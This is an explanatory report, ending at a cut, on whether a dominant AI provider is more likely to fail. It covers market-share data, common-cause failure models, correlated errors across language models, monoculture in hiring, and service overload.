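# Whether dominance makes an AI provider more likely to fail

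## What it means for dominance to change the chance of failure

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which many other products run. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try, and most others rent access to an existing model. A provider is a company that develops a foundation model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. The best-known providers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's help desk may run on the same model without the staff of either knowing it.

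A provider is dominant when its share of use is so large that many organisations depend on it. People who write about the subject agree that dominance makes a failure more damaging, because more customers are affected at once. They often confuse this with the separate question of whether dominance makes a failure more likely.

Failure can mean five things here. In an outage, the service stops answering. A serious fault in a model's behaviour is harder to spot, because the service keeps answering but its answers are systematically wrong, biased or unsafe. In a security breach, an attacker gets hold of customers' data or the model itself. Customers can also lose access while the provider is still healthy, as when a company retires a model that its customers built on, or a government forbids the sale. Finally, a provider can become insolvent. Dominance may not affect all five in the same direction.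 A very large provider may be able to afford spare data centres that prevent outages, but it may also be the one that attackers most want to break into.

### How much of the market the largest providers hold

For business use, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the three largest sellers of foundation models by API have over 60% of the global market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives a higher figure of 80% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts three companies' share of the API market among large businesses at 88% in late 2025, but that figure comes from Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result.

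All of these figures combine three companies, which makes business AI an oligopoly rather than a market dominated by one company. They also leave out organisations that download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer publishes) and run it on their own machines. As the United Nations panel points out, the developer cannot revoke these organisations' access, so they are safe from one of the five kinds of failure.

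There are more figures for consumer use, and they differ more from one another. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports shares of monthly users at the end of May from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on app and web use. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic, reports estimates of web visits from the analytics firm Similarweb. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts only clicks from chatbots to other websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimates of sessions on web and app together.

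| What the firm counts | Period (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | End of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Web visits, seven chatbots | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Clicks out to websites | April | 76.85% | 9% | n/a | Statcounter |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September | over 81% | n/a | n/a | EconoTimes |

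ChatGPT's share of consumer use in the same year ranged from under half to over four-fifths, depending on the measure. The user and session figures differ because someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but nearly all of that person's sessions are on ChatGPT. Sessions are probably the better measure of who would be stuck if a provider failed.

A provider's market share can also fall while its audience grows. Fortune (2026) reported, using data from the analytics firm Apptopia, that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later. Its audience kept growing, and the app passed one billion monthly users in May, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). This matters for any test of whether dominance makes failure more likely, because problems caused by size, such as strain on data centres,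 could get worse at a provider whose market share is shrinking.

### Severity, failure rate and joint failure

Suppose a provider has market share s. Severity, D(s), is how much damage a failure at that provider does. The provider failure rate, p(s), can be treated here as the chance that the provider fails in a given month. The expected monthly loss from that provider is then p(s) × D(s). D(s) rises with s almost by definition. This report examines the claim that p(s) also rises with s.

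Joint failure probability is a separate measure of the chance that many users, or several systems, fail at the same time. It depends on how users are distributed across providers and on whether providers fail for related reasons.

Suppose 100 organisations rely on AI, and each provider has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If all 100 use the same provider, an average of one organisation a month loses service (100 × 1%). If ten providers serve ten organisations each and fail independently, the average is also one (10 × 10 × 1%). Each organisation has the same 1% monthly risk of losing service in both cases.

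With a single provider, the chance that all 100 organisations lose service in the same month is 1%. With ten providers it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. But the chance that at least one provider fails is higher with ten providers, at 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single provider.

Concentration did not change a single organisation's chance of failure. It raised the chance of everyone failing together from 10⁻²⁰ to 1%, and lowered the chance of hearing about a failure somewhere. Because p was 1% throughout, the rise in joint failure does not show that dominant providers are more prone to failure.

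Now let the single provider's rate rise to 2%, which is what the claim says would happen.

| | Ten providers at 1% | One provider at 1% | One provider at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations losing service, monthly average | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that all 100 lose service | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that some provider fails | 9.6% | 1% | 2% |

The average toll doubles, and so does each organisation's risk. Concentration cannot cause this kind of harm if the chance of failure stays at 1%. The harm would be easy to miss because failures would make the news in only one month in fifty, compared with nearly one in ten when there were ten providers.

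The claim's importance depends on how damage, D, grows with the number of organisations that lose service. If damage is proportional to that number, the expected loss is the same in both worlds at equal p, and dominance can raise it only by raising p. But damage probably grows faster than that. When ten organisations go down, the other ninety can take over some of their work and lend them staff, but when all 100 go down nobody can. If damage grows with the square of the number that one failure takes out, the single provider's expected loss is 1% × 100² = 100 units a month, and the ten providers' combined expected loss is 10 × 1% × 10² = 10 units. Concentration then makes the expected loss ten times as large with no change in p. If the dominant provider's failure rate rose to 2%, its expected loss would be 200 units. To match its small rivals' combined 10 units, it would need a failure rate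 of 0.1%, a tenth of theirs.

The 10⁻²⁰ figure holds only if the providers fail independently. If a shared cause made all ten fail together just once in a thousand months, the chance of total failure in any given month would be about one in a thousand.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to its protective software on customers' Windows computers. The software tried to read a value that was not there. Because it runs inside the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

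Those 8.5 million machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was so great because the product's buyers were large organisations that run critical services. Market share by device would have predicted D poorly here, and the chatbot shares above may do the same.

The CrowdStrike case is very strong evidence about severity but almost no evidence about p, the chance of failure. CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed a mismatch between what the file contained and what the software expected, a mistake that a company of any size can make. To show that size made it more likely, one would need to compare the rate of faulty updates across security companies of different sizes, and a single event doesn't allow that comparison.

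A list of known incidents would not fill the gap either, because a fault that makes the news at a large vendor can go unreported at one with 200 customers. Public records therefore overrepresent the failures of large firms, and a simple tally would show p rising with s even if the true rate were flat.

A second distortion works in the opposite direction. Customers leave unreliable suppliers when they can, so a provider may be large because it was already reliable. A comparison of big and small providers could then show p falling with s even if growth made each provider more likely to fail. The causal claim is about how the same provider's failure rate changes as more of the economy depends on it, and neither a comparison of providers at one point in time nor a memorable disaster can settle that.

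### What official bodies and researchers claim

The fullest official treatment, now nearly two years old, is a section on market concentration and single points of failure in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed to it. A single point of failure is a part whose failure disrupts the entire system. The experts worried that a flaw in a widely used model could cause failures in several industries at once, for instance by exposing banks and government agencies to the same attack. This claim about severity and joint failure is uncontroversial, but they said there was little research on predicting or mitigating such failures and no established method for modelling their impact. Some of the remedies they discussed, such as technical standards and audits, would lower p, but supporting them does not require believing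 that dominance has raised it.

The latest edition has a narrower scope, and its chapter on systemic risks has no section on concentration. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, instead discuss concentration among the obstacles to managing risk, where they write that reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure". Most of the passage is again about how failures spread. A fault in one model reaches every application built on it, and separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

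One remark by Bengio and colleagues bears on the likelihood of failure. When a model serves many sectors, its developer cannot easily know all its uses, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult, and repairs after release disrupt the customers who depend on it. If that is right, widely used models should be released with more faults, and those faults should last longer. The argument is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues give no fault rates for models with wide and narrow use. It is also about breadth of use more than market share, since a small provider that sells to forty industries has the same testing problem.

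Other official bodies address p less directly. The United Nations panel's list of problems that come with concentration includes high prices, political power, the position of poorer countries, and the gap between business decisions and the public interest, but not the chance that a provider fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a way AI could threaten the financial system. The mechanism it describes is again joint failure, in which one outage, bias or exploited weakness reaches every dependent firm at the same moment.

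Insurers have to separate these risks, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes single points of failure from correlated losses, where the same outside trigger harms independent users. It also names two factors that limit the damage when a single provider fails: providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with a rival. Both would lower D(s) or the joint failure probability without making the provider itself fail less often.

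Legal scholars have tried to sort the field too. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish four levels at which AI can pose a systemic risk:

- Single-model risk comes from the pervasive adoption of one model, whose errors then appear everywhere at once.
- Multi-model risk arises when several models fail in step, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.
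- Model-platform risk arises when companies embed AI in large platforms, such as social media, and create feedback loops.
- Model-institution risk arises when courts, police forces or banks build AI into their decisions. Predictive policing is the example, where a model trained on biased records steers patrols and so entrenches the bias.

The single-model level concerns how severe a failure is, and the multi-model level concerns whether models fail together. In the feedback loops, by contrast, using the system helps produce the fault, so more use could mean more faults. But these loops arise from how a platform or a police force uses a model, and a provider with a small market share could supply either one.

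Economists come closest to arguing directly about p(s), and their arguments point in both directions. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Training costs a great deal and each further use costs very little, so a provider's average cost keeps falling as it grows. They expect this to weaken market discipline, and they want regulators to enforce standards of quality, safety and reliability because customers without an alternative cannot enforce them. On that reasoning, a dominant provider can let its service get worse, so p rises with s.

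They also give a reason for the opposite effect. Competing companies may rush products out and spend less on safety research, whereas a provider with a secure lead can take its time and will itself bear more of the losses from any accident. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. On this argument, p falls as s grows. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between an outage, which customers notice within minutes, and a subtle fault in a model's behaviour, which they may not notice for months.

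## Why backup systems and rival models fail together

Ten providers that fail for unrelated reasons will almost never all fail in the same month, but real backups seldom fail independently. A nuclear plant may keep a second emergency pump in case the first fails, but the spare won't help if a technician has fitted both with the same type of faulty seal. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first official guideline for modelling such failures to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

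The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups together components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By that definition, two AI providers that rent data centres from the same cloud company belong in one group, even if they are competitors.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that one unit fails in a given period, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the units. A unit then has a chance βp of failing from the shared cause and a chance (1 − β)p of failing for reasons of its own. Two units fail together if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail on its own account:

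P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

If two systems each have a 1% chance of failing (p = 0.01), and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that takes down both (β = 0.1), the chance that both fail is about 0.00108. Separate failures contribute 0.000081 of that and the shared cause contributes 0.001. The total is roughly 11 times the 0.0001 that independent failures would give.

| | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.1 |
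|---|---|---|
| Two units, each with p = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Three units, each with p = 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| Two units, each with p = 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |

Almost all the risk now comes from the shared cause, so a third unit barely helps. Making each unit ten times as reliable cuts the risk only about tenfold, whereas it would cut the risk a hundredfold if the two units failed independently.

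β has no effect on p. Each pump fails 1% of the time whether β is zero or one. So if dominance makes rival providers more alike, it raises β, and with it the joint failure probability, but the leader itself fails no more often than before. The exception, which concerns how developers test their models, comes up below.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. The NRC's handbook also lists two more detailed models, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which can represent a cause that disables only two of four units. All three need records of past failures to estimate their parameters. The nuclear industry has collected such records for decades, but AI providers have a short history and change their AI models every few months, so any β for them would be close to a guess.

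### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Pumps wear out at least partly at random, so a spare is useful. Software fails because of design errors, which identical copies share, so a spare copy fails on the same inputs and gives no protection. To address this, researchers in the late 1970s proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and do so independently, at least two will be wrong on the same input only about 0.03% of the time.

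In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the tests differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from every one. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

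Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input in about 127 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

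Copying doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since each one turned up at both universities. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. It came from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, and they had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities that had caused trouble there.

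The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and several of his former students argued that a class of students with no prescribed method had shown only what casual programming produces. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own UCLA experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

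Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was beside the point, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA team had not reported how often failures coincided. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

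Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but they were right on the narrow question of independence. NASA ran a further study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with one of the critics, John Kelly, on the team. According to the reply, its 20 programs from four universities also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The critics' point about size was better, because a few hundred lines of student code cannot show how strongly failures would coincide in a large industrial system. Knight and Leveson had themselves said in 1986 that their finding might not extend to other programs.

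Voting also helped a great deal despite the shared faults. By the reply's figures, a single program failed about 700 times per million tests, and three programs deciding by majority vote failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the majority vote would have failed about once.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in place of the students. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages from the 1986 specification.

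| Who wrote the programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 | 10 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 | 71 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 | 7 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 | 71 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', so their failures would hardly ever have coincided if they had been independent. Instead, they coincided about 425 times in each language. The similar counts suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused these shared failures whichever language the agents used. All the agents worked from one specification, which may account for some of the overlap, but using agents from five competing vendors did not prevent shared mistakes.

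### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the job that would fail on x. This is the input's difficulty. Pick two of those programs at random. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², because the two authors had nothing to do with each other. To get the chance that both fail on an input nobody has chosen in advance, average θ(x)² over all the inputs. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so:

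P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, the probability that both systems fail together would be the square of the mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 98 inputs in 100 are so easy that no program ever fails on them, and the other two are so hard that half of all programs fail on each. A typical program then fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Programs written independently can still fail together, because one program's failure is good evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

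*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five kinds of input in which one program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. In that example, the backup also fails in nearly two-thirds of the cases where the first program fails.

Rival AI models would make many of the same mistakes even in a market of a hundred equal providers, because some questions are hard. This kind of correlation requires no dominant company, shared supplier or copying. To show that dominance makes rivals fail together, a study has to find more correlation than the difficulty of the questions would produce.

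### Monoculture and hiring

AI researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. The best-known result is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

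Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions on how errors change the rankings of job candidates, two firms can hire worse people overall if both use the same algorithm than if both use human evaluators, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the humans. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whoever hires them. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise swaps the best with the worst. An algorithm makes the same kind of mistake but is right 87% of the time. If both firms use separate human evaluators, their two hires have a combined value of 10.96 on average. If both use the algorithm, the average is 10.7. When the shared ranking is wrong, one firm hires the worst candidate, the other hires the second-best, and nobody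 hires the best. With separate evaluators, one firm's mistake leaves the best candidate available to the other.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to humans. A firm that switches to the algorithm while its rival still uses humans raises its average from 5.48 to 5.94, and once both use the algorithm, a firm that goes back lowers its average from 5.35 to 5.24.

The result shows that firms can each choose sensibly and still end up with a correlation that harms them as a group. It doesn't support the idea that dominance makes an AI model worse, because the scenario studied has no outages or crashes and the algorithm errs less often than the people it replaces.

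### How alike the leading models' errors are

Firms could avoid monoculture by choosing different suppliers if different companies' models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for large language models, the foundation models that produce text. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

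When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as some inputs are harder, so two unrelated students would also agree more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say future measures should allow for it. Their comparisons between pairs are more informative than the averages.

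When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, which lists models with published parameters, a shared company added about seven points and a shared architecture about eight, while higher accuracy added five.

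Models therefore make more similar mistakes as they improve, and this would happen even if no provider were dominant. A good model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on questions that other good models also get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because strong models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The models that Kim and colleagues tested are far weaker than today's. If the pattern has continued, current models make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

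Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model from a set of 20, about 20% got no interviews. If every firm used the same model, the same three-quarters of applicants would be rejected everywhere. Some of them may be a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection is necessarily a mistake.

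The simulation partly confirmed Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all shared a single model. But they made the best hires when they used the latest models from five different companies. These models are more correlated than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate, and here the accuracy helped firms more than extra diversity did.

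Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied predictions instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, estimated the probability of a yes on 568 questions that had already resolved on the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed these correlations.

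Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are this correlated reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts (Spiro gives 1.3).

The correlation between models' forecasting errors is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently type random numbers that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. On questions that resolve yes half the time, their errors will correlate at about 0.86, since both forecasts tend to be far too high when the answer is no and far too low when it is yes. A correlation of 0.77, the average in Spiro's study, is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes. Spiro compares it with values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research,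 and a fair comparison would require giving both groups the same questions. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

In a second study, Spiro tested whether people have absorbed these errors. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models'. They had, slightly, but once he allowed for the crowd's movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and statistically insignificant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models were, so they are unlikely to copy the models. Office workers with less expertise and time might behave differently.

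In a third study he compared the models' average bias on five topics with the crowd's. The two patterns already matched closely before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, but the match disappeared afterwards. With only five topics, either result could be chance. If the early match is real, the models learned their biases from human writing, and any developers who trained on the same writing would have produced models with similar biases.

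### What a dominant provider could add

None of these studies compares markets with and without a dominant provider. The argument that dominance adds to the correlation is based mostly on how AI companies build and test their models.

A developer can pay for access to the leading model, collect its answers to many prompts, and train a new model to reproduce them. This is cheaper than paying people to write the answers, but the training treats the leader's mistakes as correct. Suppose the leader is wrong on 1% of questions and the new model picks up half of those mistakes. Both models will then be wrong together on at least 0.5% of questions, or 50 times as often as two independent models that are each wrong on 1%.

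When one provider dominates, its followers all learn from the same model and tend to pick up the same mistakes. If five providers were equally good, followers would copy different ones and their mistakes would differ. Dominance doesn't change the leader's own failure rate, and the followers' rates may even fall, since they probably learn more from the best model than they would have on their own.

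Kim and colleagues found one pair of models that looks like a case of copying. A Google model and a model from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. They know of no public statement that links the two. Similar training alone is unlikely to produce agreement that close, so some common origin is probable, such as a licensed component or training on the other model's outputs. One pair among the thousands on HELM is poor evidence that copying is common. (A model trained on its own earlier outputs raises a different problem, which a later section covers.)

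Shared training data can cause shared errors even without a dominant provider, because all the large developers train on much of the same public internet. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate two sources of error in models trained on the same dataset. If a mistake depends on random choices made during training, a second training run on the same data may well avoid it. But if the data contain nothing about a certain kind of case, every model trained on them will lack that information. Their theory covers yes-or-no classification, and they leave models that share a pretrained foundation for future work.

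Suppose a lender has 1,000 records, and one person in 1,000 belongs to a small group whose members are good borrowers for unusual reasons. The chance that the data contain nobody from that group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If nobody from the group is included, ten models trained on the data may all reject the same good borrower. The lender needs about 4,600 records to bring the chance down to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid a requirement of this kind.

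If ten developers each collect 1,000 records of their own, the chance that all ten miss the group is about 0.005%. A single dominant developer with all 10,000 records has the same chance of missing it, while each small developer has a 37% chance. So when size brings more data, it lowers the provider's failure rate, and the dominant firm's customers are better off than those of any one small rival. If ten providers all train on the same 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that they all miss the group together.

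Using AI models to grade other AI models is the exception mentioned earlier, where shared errors can raise p itself. Developers do this because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company on HELM grade the other models' answers, then compared the grades with the true scores. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

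Suppose a model gets 30 questions out of 100 wrong, and the judge is wrong on 20 of those 30. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, as the average pair of models on HELM did, the judge will pass 12 wrong answers. If they had chosen their wrong answers at random, it would pass about seven. A developer that relies on such a judge before release will ship faults that a judge less similar to the model would have caught, so its model will fail more often.

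A small company that grades its new model with its old one has the same problem, so the developer's market share isn't the cause. Dominance might, however, affect outside review. If auditors, customers and rivals all rent the leader's model to review AI systems, they are most likely to miss the leader's own faults. This seems plausible, but it is an inference from how the judges behaved on exam questions, and real reviewers may also use people or ordinary software. Kim and colleagues advise testing each judge on questions with known answers before trusting its grades.

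For now, there is much stronger evidence that difficult questions and shared data make models err together than that a leading model does. Researchers could test the leader's influence directly by collecting questions that it gets wrong but most models answer correctly, then checking whether models released after it became popular repeat its mistakes. Those mistakes would be hard to explain by difficulty.

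### How much deliberate diversity helps

A customer who wants protection from shared mistakes can choose providers that are as different as possible. Littlewood and colleagues review the theory of this, which Littlewood and Miller worked out in 1989. Two programs built by different methods, A and B, have two difficulty functions, because what is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The chance that both fail is then:

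P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose two models each fail on a random half of a hard 2% of inputs. If the hard 2% is the same for both, they fail together on 0.5% of all inputs. If their hard inputs don't overlap, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. In principle, deliberate diversity can therefore remove the penalty that Eckhardt and Lee identified. But Littlewood and colleagues don't think anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and they expect the difficulties of different methods to be positively related in most cases.

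In all the controlled studies they know of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. But results varied a lot, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-program systems were less reliable than some of their single programs. A backup that is very different from the main system but much worse can also be a poorer choice than a second system built by the same method.

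Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use different versions of the same software within an aircraft. Airbus did so in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification didn't depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers, which it saw as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both manufacturers used more than one type of processor in each aircraft.

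Buying from two competing AI companies adds little diversity, because by Spiro's account they share much of their training data, similar methods of training on human feedback, and the same basic architecture. A customer can choose a better pair by running models on its own past cases and counting the cases that both get wrong. Two models with slightly lower scores may make a better pair than the two at the top of a leaderboard if they make mistakes on different cases. Kim and colleagues have asked leaderboards to routinely publish comparisons of models' shared errors.

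A second provider also helps less when the customer can't see the failure. If a service stops answering, the customer knows at once and can switch to the backup, as long as it is still running. When a model gives a wrong answer in a confident tone, the customer has no reason to switch. To catch these errors, the customer has to run both models on every case and investigate when they disagree, which costs about twice as much and still misses the cases where both give the same wrong answer. On HELM, models gave the same wrong answer to more than half of the questions that both got wrong.

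For the most important decisions, a backup that works on a different principle is safer than a second language model. Aircraft carry instruments that measure speed in physically different ways, and a hospital can back up its chatbot with a form and a pharmacist. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even different designs don't guarantee independent failures, because the people who design the instruments can make the same mistake. But a pharmacist is less likely than a second model to repeat the chatbot's mistakes, because the pharmacist has not learned from the same web pages.

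In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that systems fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing before one can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

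A bank can compare two models on 4,600 old loan applications in an afternoon. If each month counts as one trial of whether two providers go down together, 4,600 trials take more than 380 years. Customers who worry about outages can't wait that long. Like the designers of nuclear plants, they have to find out what the two providers have in common, such as a cloud company or a chip supplier, and pick a backup that doesn't share it.

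## Growth, overload and outages

An AI service can go down even when nothing in it is broken, if more requests arrive than its computers can handle. The trouble starts well before that point. Engineers call the proportion of capacity in use the utilisation, ρ. In the simplest model of a queue, a single server handles requests one at a time, and the requests arrive at random and need random amounts of work. A new request finds ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it on average. Each takes one service time, meaning the average time needed to handle a request, and the new request then needs one for itself. Its total time in the system is therefore:

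1 + ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1/(1 − ρ) service times

In a simple queue with one server, the average response time is 2 service times at 50% load, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. If a chatbot needs two seconds to answer a question, its users wait ten seconds at 80% load and forty at 95%. Real AI services spread their work over thousands of chips, so the figures differ, but delays still climb steeply as load nears capacity.

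A busy service also has less spare capacity to absorb a surge in traffic. If traffic rises by 10% at a service running at 80%, the load goes to 88% and the wait to about 8 service times. At a service running at 95%, the same rise takes the load to 104.5%, and the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. Most programs stop waiting after a fixed time, so their users see error messages.

A provider's utilisation is its demand divided by its capacity, so it rises when demand grows faster than the provider can add chips, whatever its market share. Suppose a small provider starts at 70% utilisation, and its demand grows 15% a month while its capacity grows 5%. It reaches 92% after three months and passes 100% after four. A provider with ten times as many users that also starts at 70% stays there if its demand and capacity both grow 5% a month.

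Size on its own helps a provider avoid overload, because random ups and downs in demand partly cancel out. If a service expects 100 independent requests a second, the actual number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10%. If it expects 10,000, the number varies by about 100, or 1%. The larger service can therefore run safely with proportionally less spare capacity. The advantage disappears when many people use the service at once for the same reason, such as a news story or the start of the working day.

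### Backlogs and retry storms

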